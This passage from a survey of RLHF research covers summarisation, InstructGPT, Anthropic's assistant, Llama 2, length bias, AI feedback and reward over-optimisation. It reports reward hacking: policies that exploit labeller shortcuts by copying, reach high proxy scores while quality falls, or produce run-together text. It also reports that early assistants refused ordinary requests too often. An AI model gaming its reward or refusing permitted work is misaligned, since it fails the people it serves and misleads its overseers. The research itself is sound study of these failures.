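Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Both come with summaries written by people. Reddit users often add a short version of their post under the label TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), and the CNN and Daily Mail websites print highlights beside their articles. For each kind of text, the main model learned from 60,000 choices by contractors. Contractors then compared its summaries with others on 1,024 texts, with three voting on each.

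| The RLHF model's summary against | Reddit posts won | News articles won |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised baseline | 97% | 80% |
| Human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The model's summaries beat those by human writers 96% of the time but lost to a rule that copies the opening of the source (last row). The model had also come to rely mostly on copying, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. It was somewhat selective and rarely copied a greeting such as "hi" from the top of a post, but GPT-2 already skipped greetings before any training on feedback.

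Copying helps keep a summary accurate, because a sentence taken from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind. For the RLHF model, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised baseline, which paraphrased and often mixed up names. The instructions told contractors to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying.

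Ziegler and colleagues didn't think this explained why contractors preferred copied sentences to summaries by people. They suspected that the contractors were taking a shortcut, since checking whether a summary is copied takes much less time than checking whether it is good. The model had learned the contractors' preferences, which differed from what the researchers wanted. When picking the best of four summaries of Reddit posts, the contractors made the same choice as the researchers 46% of the time, compared with about 60% agreement among the researchers and 25% expected by chance.

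### Managing the labellers

The reward model trained on the contractors' choices as they came in, so by the time anyone noticed a careless worker, it might already have learned from that worker's answers. Experiments with synthetic labels don't reveal this drawback of online feedback. Even so, online feedback produced summaries that beat those from a fixed set of comparisons about two-thirds of the time. As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues proposed collecting a large batch of comparisons, training on it, and then collecting another batch on the improved model's summaries.

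Stiennon and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, worked this way in 2020. They also spent far more effort on the people:

1. New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some of these, the software showed them at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why.
2. In the main task, a labeller first read each summary without the post and wrote down what it seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss.
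3. The labeller then read the post and marked, on a nine-point scale, which summary was better and how confidently.
4. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare labellers. They answered questions in a chat room, discussed disagreements by video call and dismissed the weakest performers.

The researchers paid labellers by the hour, so labellers didn't earn more by rushing. On one set of comparisons, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The margins of error (two and four points, respectively) overlap, so the difference doesn't show that labellers were more consistent. Across all the training data, labellers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

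Copying largely disappeared. By one measure of word-pair overlap, the larger RLHF model took 46% of its summary from the post, compared with 49% for its supervised baseline. Summaries that only copied sentences from a Reddit post now did badly with the labellers, whereas in 2019 contractors had preferred the post's first three sentences to the poster's own summary 97% of the time.

Better labelling is probably part of the reason, but the 2020 models had also first learned to imitate human summaries, whereas the 2019 model that copied began as plain GPT-2. Ziegler and colleagues had also trained a model that started by imitating human summaries, and it copied whole sentences from Reddit posts only 6% of the time.

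### The Reddit results

For the 2020 study, Stiennon and colleagues kept about 123,000 Reddit posts whose writers had included a summary of 24 to 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). More than half came from one forum about relationships. Labellers made 64,832 comparisons between summaries. The researchers trained RLHF models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters.

Labellers preferred the smaller model's summaries to the posters' own 61% of the time. A supervised model ten times its size managed 43%. The 6.7-billion model did better still, at roughly 70%, but it also wrote longer summaries than the posters did. To adjust for length, the researchers fitted a formula to the labellers' choices, which can be written as

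P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(q(A) − q(B) + c × log(length of A / length of B)))]

where q is a single number for the quality of each system's summaries and c measures how much labellers favour length. Setting the two lengths equal makes the last term zero and leaves the preference due to quality alone. A quality gap of 0.62, for example, gives 65%, and a further 0.23 from length would raise that to 70%. This is about the size of the correction for the 6.7-billion model, whose adjusted figure is about 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

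The adjustment for length may be too harsh. A longer summary can include more of the post, and using the available room is reasonable under a fixed limit of 48 tokens. When labellers scored separate qualities from 1 to 7, the RLHF models beat the supervised ones on coherence, accuracy and coverage, most clearly on coverage. Labellers gave the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for its supervised baseline and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

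A short post asking for dating advice illustrates the change. A nervous 20-year-old is going on his first ever date the next day, cycling to the beach with a girl he met at a festival, and wants tips. The supervised model's summary mentions the girl, the beach and the question of what to bring, but not that this is a first date or that he is nervous. The RLHF model's summary includes both, along with the cycling and the request for tips, but leaves out how recently they met. His own summary calls it a first date after three years in a relationship, which could puzzle a reader who hasn't seen the post. The RLHF model's summary is slightly longer, at 28 words, compared with 25 for the supervised model's and 21 for his own. The researchers chose this post because it was short, so it can't be used to measure the difference between the models.

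### News articles without news training

Stiennon and colleagues then gave the Reddit models news articles to summarise, with no further training. Labellers scored the results from 1 to 7.

| Summary | Average length (characters) | Overall score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 |
| RLHF on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
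| The news sites' own highlights | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a larger model supervised on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The RLHF model, trained on Reddit, nearly matched a model of the same size trained on news, though its summaries were little more than half as long. The supervised model trained on Reddit did much worse. Some of what the labellers rewarded on Reddit evidently applies to summaries in general, not only to summaries of posts about relationships.

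Copying the first three sentences ranked highest again, so the researchers read a sample of 143 comparisons between the copied openings and the news sites' highlights. In 20 of them, labellers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. Thirteen of those 20 highlights left out a key point, often because the sites had written them for people who had already seen the headline, and ten included information not in the article. The researchers concluded that the labellers had judged sensibly. The contractors who preferred copied news text in 2019 may therefore sometimes have been right too, and beating the highlights is weak evidence that a summary is good.

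### The missing comparison

The posters' own summaries are also a modest standard, since people write them quickly and without pay. The supervised models learned from these summaries, while the RLHF models also benefited from thousands of hours of careful labelling. Perhaps spending those hours writing excellent summaries for a supervised model to imitate would have improved it just as much. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked this baseline and said it would have cost too much.

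*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) compared RLHF with imitation of human-written summaries on passages from books. The same labellers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of summaries, and a comparison took a third as long as writing an example. With 5,000 examples and 5,000 comparisons, RLHF did about as well as imitating 10,000 examples. With 10,000 of each, it clearly beat imitating 20,000 examples, although the labelling took only as long as writing about 13,300. Comparisons therefore helped most once the model had already learned a good deal from examples. The test covered only one model size and one kind of text, but it supports the view that the 2020 gains did not come only from spending more on labels.

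The results also depend on the researchers' own standard for a better summary. Stiennon and colleagues defined the task as writing summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they trained, monitored and retained labellers based on agreement with the researchers. High agreement shows that the labellers had learned this standard, but not whether other readers would share it. The researchers themselves warned against treating their own labels as the gold standard for tasks on which people disagree more. The reward model also captured the standard imperfectly, and training too hard against an early version of it led to over-optimisation.

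### Books too long for the judges to read

A Reddit post takes a minute to read, but the books in the 2021 work averaged over 100,000 words. Wu and colleagues estimated that having someone read a whole book before giving feedback would make each label more than 50 times as expensive. They divided the job up instead:

1. Software cuts the book into passages, and a model summarises each one, with its summaries of earlier passages as background.
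2. The software joins a run of these summaries together, and the same model summarises the result.
3. The process repeats until one summary of the whole book remains.

Labellers compared summaries at every level, but judged each one only against the text the model had just summarised. At the upper levels, that text was a set of earlier summaries, so a labeller could approve a summary that faithfully repeated their errors.

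For the final test, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new for the models to have seen. Two labellers read each book in full, wrote a summary and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The best model had 175 billion parameters. Over 5% of its summaries scored a 6, and over 15% scored a 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores, but they were much better on average. RLHF clearly beat imitation for the largest model, and did so by a smaller margin for a model with 6 billion parameters.

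The whole-book summaries scored well below the partial summaries the model built them from. Errors in the partial summaries added up, and the results often read like lists of events. Some mistakes came from dividing the book into passages. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal, and a labeller who saw only the passage could easily have approved. Training on the upper levels of the process, where labellers might have caught problems with the whole, didn't improve the final summaries.

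### Later reruns, with models as readers

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the 2020 Reddit experiment with openly available models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, training each four times. As in the original, larger models did better. Summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat the posters' own nearly 80% of the time, and RLHF models did better than supervised ones at every summary length.

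Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs failed. Their summaries earned a high reward but had words run together without spaces, and they beat the posters' own summaries less than 20% of the time.

The rerun is good evidence that other people can make the training work, though not every time. It is weaker evidence about what human readers prefer, because the judge was GPT-3.5, a language model, so the 80% can't be compared directly with the human figures from 2020. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 chose RLHF summaries more often when the summaries were longer, but couldn't tell whether it simply favoured length. They trained on the comparisons Stiennon and colleagues had released, so they didn't test whether a different team of labellers would have produced an equally useful reward model.

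*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) reports a similar result with two other models. Ordinary RLHF beat the supervised baseline at summarizing Reddit posts 70% and 68% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge.

### Preferred but less faithful

A reader can like a summary that contains a mistake. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) used two automatic measures, where higher scores are better, to check whether summaries of Reddit posts were consistent with the posts.

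| Model | AlignScore before RLHF | After | FactCC before RLHF | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 43.2 | 41.5 |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 30.9 | 34.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2 | 91.4 | 90.2 | 73.7 | 64.1 |

Five of the six scores fell after training on human preferences. The LLaMA model had been through general RLHF before its release, so its row shows the effect of additional RLHF specific to summaries.

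Ye and colleagues also trained models to be consistent with the source, using labels from other automatic measures. These models scored higher than the RLHF models on both measures in the table. Yet when ChatGPT judged overall quality, it chose the RLHF summaries 57% to 61% of the time. The reasons it gave suggested that it chose them for their extra detail, which also gives a model more chances to make errors.

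This conflicts with the 2020 study, in which labellers rated the RLHF summaries more accurate than the supervised ones. The models and training differed, and the automatic measures are sometimes wrong, as their disagreement about GPT-J suggests. The 2020 labellers were also unusually well trained to spot inaccuracies. A cautious reading is that RLHF can make summaries more accurate when labellers check for accuracy, but a general preference for one summary over another doesn't ensure accuracy.

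In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), crowd workers ranked human-written summaries against those of five recent general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. The workers ranked the human summary higher 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the model. The human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence.

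Several earlier studies had found that people liked language models' summaries as much as human ones or more. Liu and colleagues attributed this to asking for a single overall verdict, which can lead raters to miss thin content when the writing is smooth. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own raters preferred the human summaries even when giving an overall verdict. Those raters had also scored each quality separately, which may have drawn their attention to content. The material was also harder, including Chinese novels, EU laws and recorded academic talks, and the human summaries came partly from professionals and subject experts, unlike the TL;DRs on Reddit.

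Even faithfulness scores depend on how faithfulness is judged. Human writers often add background that isn't in the source. The labellers in 2020 marked the news sites' highlights down for this, but Liu and colleagues also checked claims against outside sources, so true background counted in a summary's favour. On that test, the human summaries scored higher on average than the models' summaries. But when only the source counted, the human summaries of popular-science articles scored below the models' average.

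These results don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because Liu and colleagues tested finished products and had no versions of the same models without preference training. The 2020 study is better evidence of that effect, because people compared summaries from RLHF models with summaries from supervised models of the same size.

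## Instruction following and chat compared by human raters

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied RLHF at OpenAI to the mixture of requests people make of a general assistant, including poems, advice, translations and computer code. They called the resulting models InstructGPT. A labeller who judges only summaries can learn what a good one looks like, but with such varied requests a labeller has to work out what each person wanted before judging the answer.

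InstructGPT started as GPT-3, a language model that had only learned to continue web text. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

### Forty labellers and three steps

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI. It chose people who agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and who wrote good answers to delicate prompts. Of the 19 who answered a survey, most were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%). The prompts came mainly from customers trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, and about 96% were in English.

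Training had three steps:

1. GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that labellers had written to about 13,000 prompts. The result is the supervised baseline.
2. For another set of 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from all of them.
3. PPO trained the supervised model to raise the reward model's score on about 31,000 customer prompts, with the usual KL penalty.

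At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs together in step 2, and the reward model overfitted because the same answer could appear in as many as eight pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. Most of the ranked answers came from supervised models and some from models trained with PPO, so there was little online feedback.

### Which model won, and against what

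The best-known result is that labellers preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The researchers inferred this by comparing each model with the 175-billion-parameter supervised baseline, against which the small InstructGPT did better than the large GPT-3. The often-quoted win rates of 85% and 71% are for the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT. In the table below, every opponent is the same size as the InstructGPT model it is compared with.

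| Opponent | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---:|
| GPT-3 | 85% (±3) |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | 71% (±4) |
| GPT-3 trained on T0, a collection of standard language tasks | 79% (±4) |
| GPT-3 trained on FLAN, a similar collection | 78% (±4) |
| Supervised baseline | 73% (±2) |

The last row is the best measure of RLHF's effect, since the others also include the effect of the labellers' written answers. It still isn't a pure comparison of methods, because the supervised baseline learned from 13,000 prompts, while InstructGPT also learned from 33,000 rankings. As with the Reddit summaries, no baseline was trained on the extra answers that labellers could have written with the same labour.

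Two checks suggested that the comparison was fair. The test prompts were written for InstructGPT models, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. A second group of labellers, who had produced no training data and taken no screening test, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group, so the models hadn't just learned the quirks of the original 40 labellers. However, both groups came from the same agencies, and neither had written the prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted.

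The researchers also changed the labellers' top priority from helpfulness during training to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation, because those were what the researchers ultimately cared about.

### Truth, toxicity and standard tests

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When the 175-billion-parameter models were scored automatically, GPT-3 got 25%, the supervised baseline 27% and InstructGPT 69%, so nearly all the gain came from RLHF. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, however, was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 of the same size. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, such as summarising, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

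Some of the caution was excessive. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed several factors and outcomes. They suspect it learned this habit because they had told labellers to reward humility. InstructGPT could also accept a false premise, as when it offered several theories about why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

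The evidence on toxicity is weaker. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction the two models did not differ, and when instructed to be as offensive as possible, InstructGPT was much more toxic because it followed instructions better. RLHF may not have caused the reduction in toxicity, since with the respectful instruction the supervised baseline scored 0.199 on the automatic toxicity scale, close to InstructGPT's 0.196, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 0.233. Tests of social bias showed no improvement.

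RLHF also made the model worse at some things it could already do, which the researchers call an alignment tax. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. Higher is better in every row.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | RLHF alone | RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
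| Reasoning over a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the remedy, which is the version the researchers call InstructGPT. While PPO was running, the model also kept practising on text from GPT-3's original training data. The full objective was

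average of [r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of log π(original text)

with β at 0.02 and γ at 27.8. The first part is the usual reward with its KL penalty, and the second rewards the model for still predicting ordinary text well. A stronger KL penalty didn't do the same job. On the 1.3-billion model, the researchers raised β to 2, a hundred times its normal value, and the losses on SQuADv2 and DROP remained while the reward fell sharply.

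The remedy worked less well when the prompt had no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2. The supervised baseline scored 15.8, so most of the loss came from imitating the labellers' answers.

### Anthropic's assistant, updated weekly

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave their labellers much less direction in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers talked with a 52-billion-parameter model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two replies, using their own idea of what that meant. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers selected workers for lively, well-written conversations rather than for agreement with the researchers, and that agreement was low.

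This team also skipped the first of OpenAI's three steps. They applied RLHF directly to a model already trained to behave as if its prompt always contained examples of a good assistant.

For about five weeks, the researchers retrained the models roughly every week. Crowdworkers compared replies from the latest models, and the researchers added these comparisons to the earlier ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy on all the data. They expected the improved policy to produce better replies, which would help the reward model learn to distinguish good replies from very good ones.

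Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained with the weekly data to one trained without it. But the preferred assistant also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of replies from the starting model. They trained another on the same number of comparisons, divided equally among replies from the starting model, best-of-n sampling and the weekly RLHF models. Everything else was the same, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

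This control, which the tower-building experiment in the Playhouse lacked, rules out the amount of data as the source of the gain. The gain could still come partly from the best-of-n replies, which needed no weekly updates, and partly from the crowdworkers, who the researchers think improved as the project went on.

### Helpful or harmless

A reward model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance at predicting which reply was less harmful, and one trained only on the harmlessness comparisons did far worse than chance at predicting which reply was more helpful. The two goals can conflict. Helping someone plan a bank robbery is helpful in the narrow sense but harmful, and a model could be harmless by refusing every request.

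Early policies refused too often. Many gave the same exaggerated reply to anything slightly sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to how they collected the data. "I can't answer that" earns a high harmlessness score and is easy to learn. Crowdworkers had also picked the more harmful reply at each turn, which made conversations increasingly harmful. The reward model's training data therefore lacked really good answers to harmful requests, such as ones that explain the problem and try to talk the person out of it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed this. The researchers advised others to have people pick the better reply in both the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks.

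Larger reward models were less affected by the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest.

Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF damages other abilities, and for large models their answer was "an almost-categorical no." After RLHF, their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on most standard tests when given no worked examples and held steady when given some, while small models got worse. RLHF also improved large models specially trained to write Python, although a well-chosen prompt did slightly better.

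This seems to contradict the InstructGPT results, but the two teams used mostly different tests. OpenAI's worst losses were in reading comprehension and translation, which aren't among Anthropic's main tests. On HellaSwag, which both teams used, OpenAI's large model scored lower after RLHF alone while Anthropic's scored higher, so the size of the tax must also depend on how the training is done.

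Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to compose ideal conversations. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies to the writers' about 56% of the time. The researchers are wary of this result because many of the writers' questions were easy. Crowdworkers also often preferred replies containing broken web links.

### Llama 2's five rounds

Meta followed a similar plan with far more data. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a chat model with up to 70 billion parameters, trained using 1.4 million human comparisons collected in weekly batches. Meta stopped collecting written answers at 27,540. When its researchers checked 180 examples by hand, the supervised model's answers were often as good as the annotators' own, so they shifted their effort to comparisons.

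Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two goals can conflict. The safety score became the reward if the prompt had a safety tag or the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score. An answer scoring 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety would receive a reward of 0.1, before rescaling. At the 0.15 threshold, 89% of flagged answers were unsafe, but only 55% of unsafe answers were flagged.

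The researchers trained five successive versions. In each round, the latest model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the model learned to imitate those. Only the last version also used PPO, which was applied after this step. Version 3 learned only from the answers of version 2 and got worse at writing rhyming poems, so later versions also learned from the best answers of every earlier round.

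The final Llama 2 chat model's results against ChatGPT depended on the judge. It scored well ahead on Meta's own reward models and won more than 60% of the time when GPT-4 was the judge. Human raters, on about 4,000 prompts, preferred the 70-billion-parameter model 36% of the time, preferred ChatGPT 32.5% of the time and called 31.5% a tie. The prompts included no coding or reasoning. The human comparison is also less direct evidence about RLHF than OpenAI's, because ChatGPT and Llama 2 differed in more than RLHF, including their original training.

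### How much of a win is length?

As with summaries, RLHF tends to make answers longer, which may partly explain why raters prefer them. OpenAI told its labellers to mark down long or rambling answers, but the InstructGPT win rates above are not adjusted for length, so we can't tell from them how much length contributed.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, tested the question directly by replacing the reward model with a ruler. An answer's reward was

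R(y) = 1 − |length of y / L − 1|

where L is a target length. With L at 156 tokens, an answer of 156 tokens earns 1 and an answer of 78 earns 0.5, whatever either of them contains. The researchers used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on this reward, and others on ordinary learned rewards, in three settings: questions with human comparisons from the WebGPT project, technical questions with upvotes from StackExchange, and conversations with automatically generated preferences (RLCD). The table shows how often each method beat the supervised baseline.

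| Method | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on answer length did about as well as the learned reward, and the learned rewards themselves largely reflected length. On WebGPT, ordinary RLHF raised the average reward by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that came from higher scores among answers of similar length. The corresponding figures were 0.48 of 0.89 on StackExchange and 0.25 of 0.94 on RLCD.

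Length alone doesn't explain the judge's preferences in the last row. On WebGPT, the longest of eight supervised answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the length-trained model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues think the KL penalty is responsible, because a model that must write more while staying close to normal text can't simply repeat itself and may become more descriptive.

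Simulated annotators built on language models judged the answers in these tests, and they may favor longer answers more than people do. The models were small, and the WebGPT reward model predicted people's choices only 61.5% of the time, so length may have been the easiest pattern to learn. The best evidence from human judges is still the 2020 summarization study, in which length explained only part of the gain from RLHF.

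Shortening the answers didn't always lower their ratings much. In one WebGPT run, rescaling the rewards cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128, and the judge rated the shorter answers almost as highly. But every attempt to control length still left answers longer than the baseline's, and some attempts made training fail.

Evaluators instead corrected scores for length afterwards. In AlpacaEval, a language model compares each system's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Developers could raise their scores by making answers longer, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the system and the difference in length. It then estimates the win rate if the lengths had been equal, much as Stiennon and colleagues had done for summaries.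 The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public voting site, from 0.93 to 0.98. This supports the correction only to the extent that the site's voters aren't influenced by length themselves.

### Do the labels have to come from people?

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's judgments, based on a written list of principles. People still compared responses for helpfulness.

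*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) reports an experiment in which people judged the outputs of policies trained on human comparisons and policies trained on comparisons made by a language model.

| Measure | Supervised baseline | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Summaries: preferred to the baseline | – | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the baseline | – | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless | 64% | 76% | 88% |

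Raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, which is no real difference. When the labelling model was no larger than the policy, raters still preferred the AI-labelled policy's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. Combining human and AI labels did no better than using human labels alone.

Because people did the final judging, this is good evidence that AI labels can replace human ones on these tasks. The harmlessness figures are harder to interpret because raters marked each reply only as harmless or harmful, and a policy could score well by refusing too often, as Anthropic's early models did. A language model learns what people prefer from human writing, and in many cases from earlier training on human comparisons, so AI labels still depend on human input even when they replace a project's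 labellers.

### Does the algorithm matter?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without reinforcement learning. If it did as well as PPO, the gains from RLHF would come from the comparisons rather than from reinforcement learning.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares the two methods on the same starting models and data. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. On one dataset, built from StackExchange, PPO improved on the supervised model and DPO didn't. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that carefully tuned PPO beat the other methods in every test they ran, from dialogue to competitive programming. They wanted to explain why DPO often led the academic benchmarks, and they identified several settings that PPO needs to perform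 well.

So reinforcement learning helps, but only by a few points in the first study, and a team that tunes PPO badly could easily lose that gain. For most of Llama 2's RLHF stage, Meta trained the model to imitate the answers its reward model scored highest. Meta used the same technique for Llama 3, with the reward model picking the best of typically 10 to 30 answers to each prompt (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Human comparisons can therefore shape a model through what looks like ordinary supervised training.

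### One stage among several in 2026

InstructGPT's three steps were the standard recipe until developers added reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In the December 2026 lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) dates that shift to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025. Supervised training now often uses long written-out reasoning. In a common 2026 recipe, developers train specialist models, for example for different subjects, and then train a single final model to learn from all of them.

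The computing budget has changed even more. Training the largest InstructGPT with PPO took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. For Beam, a model released in October 2026, reinforcement learning took at least 1.7 times as many processor-hours as the initial training. Lambert also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training after the initial stage grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

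In Lambert's account, the big runs have models practise as agents in about a million different environments, so these figures don't mean that RLHF has grown by the same amount. Preference training covers qualities that are hard to score in those environments, such as tone, clarity and how a model handles a delicate question.

Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that the exact balance between human and AI comparisons in the latest models hasn't been made public. Companies still buy human comparisons, he reports. A small contract costs about $500,000 and typically provides weekly batches over six weeks. The early batches often go to waste while the buyer and the labellers work out what is needed. Larger programmes cost millions of dollars. AI feedback is taking over a growing share of the work, and labs now also pay people to write prompts and to work on problems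 at the limit of what models can do.

Outsiders can't check any of this against the data. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no openly available model has come with all of its human comparisons and an account of how its developers collected them. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent public collections of human comparisons made for training a model.

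## Optimising harder against a learned reward

A reward model that ranks ordinary answers well can still be unreliable when a policy is optimised hard against it. To test how far they could optimise, Stiennon and colleagues used an early version of their reward model to train a series of summarising policies with PPO, each with a different KL penalty. They then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the Reddit posters' own.

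As the penalty weakened, labellers at first liked the summaries more. When it weakened further, they liked them less, although the reward model predicted that their preference would keep rising. At the weakest penalties, summaries that the reward model scored higher tended to be worse.

Metrics that aren't learned can be over-optimised too. When the researchers used ROUGE, which measures word overlap, to pick the best of many summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models.

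### A large model in the judge's place

Every point on such a curve requires a new round of human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that cost by putting a model in the labellers' place. They took InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the gold model. The experiment had four steps:

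1. A language model that had learned to imitate InstructGPT's example answers wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts.
2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as the better one.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons. These are the proxies.
4. Best-of-n sampling or PPO pushed up the proxy's score, while the researchers tracked the gold score.

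The gold score serves the same purpose for text as the hidden game score did in the Atari experiments. Because gold scores are so easy to obtain, the researchers could measure whole curves for many reward models.

### Two curves and their peaks

The proxy's score kept climbing while the gold score climbed, levelled off and fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R for the gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted the results:

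best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the improvement wears off. Both depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n formula was chosen using data up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6) and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10). The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

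Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

The example in the table uses invented coefficients: α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

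| KL divergence | n required for best-of-n | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| 100 | – | – | 0.39 |

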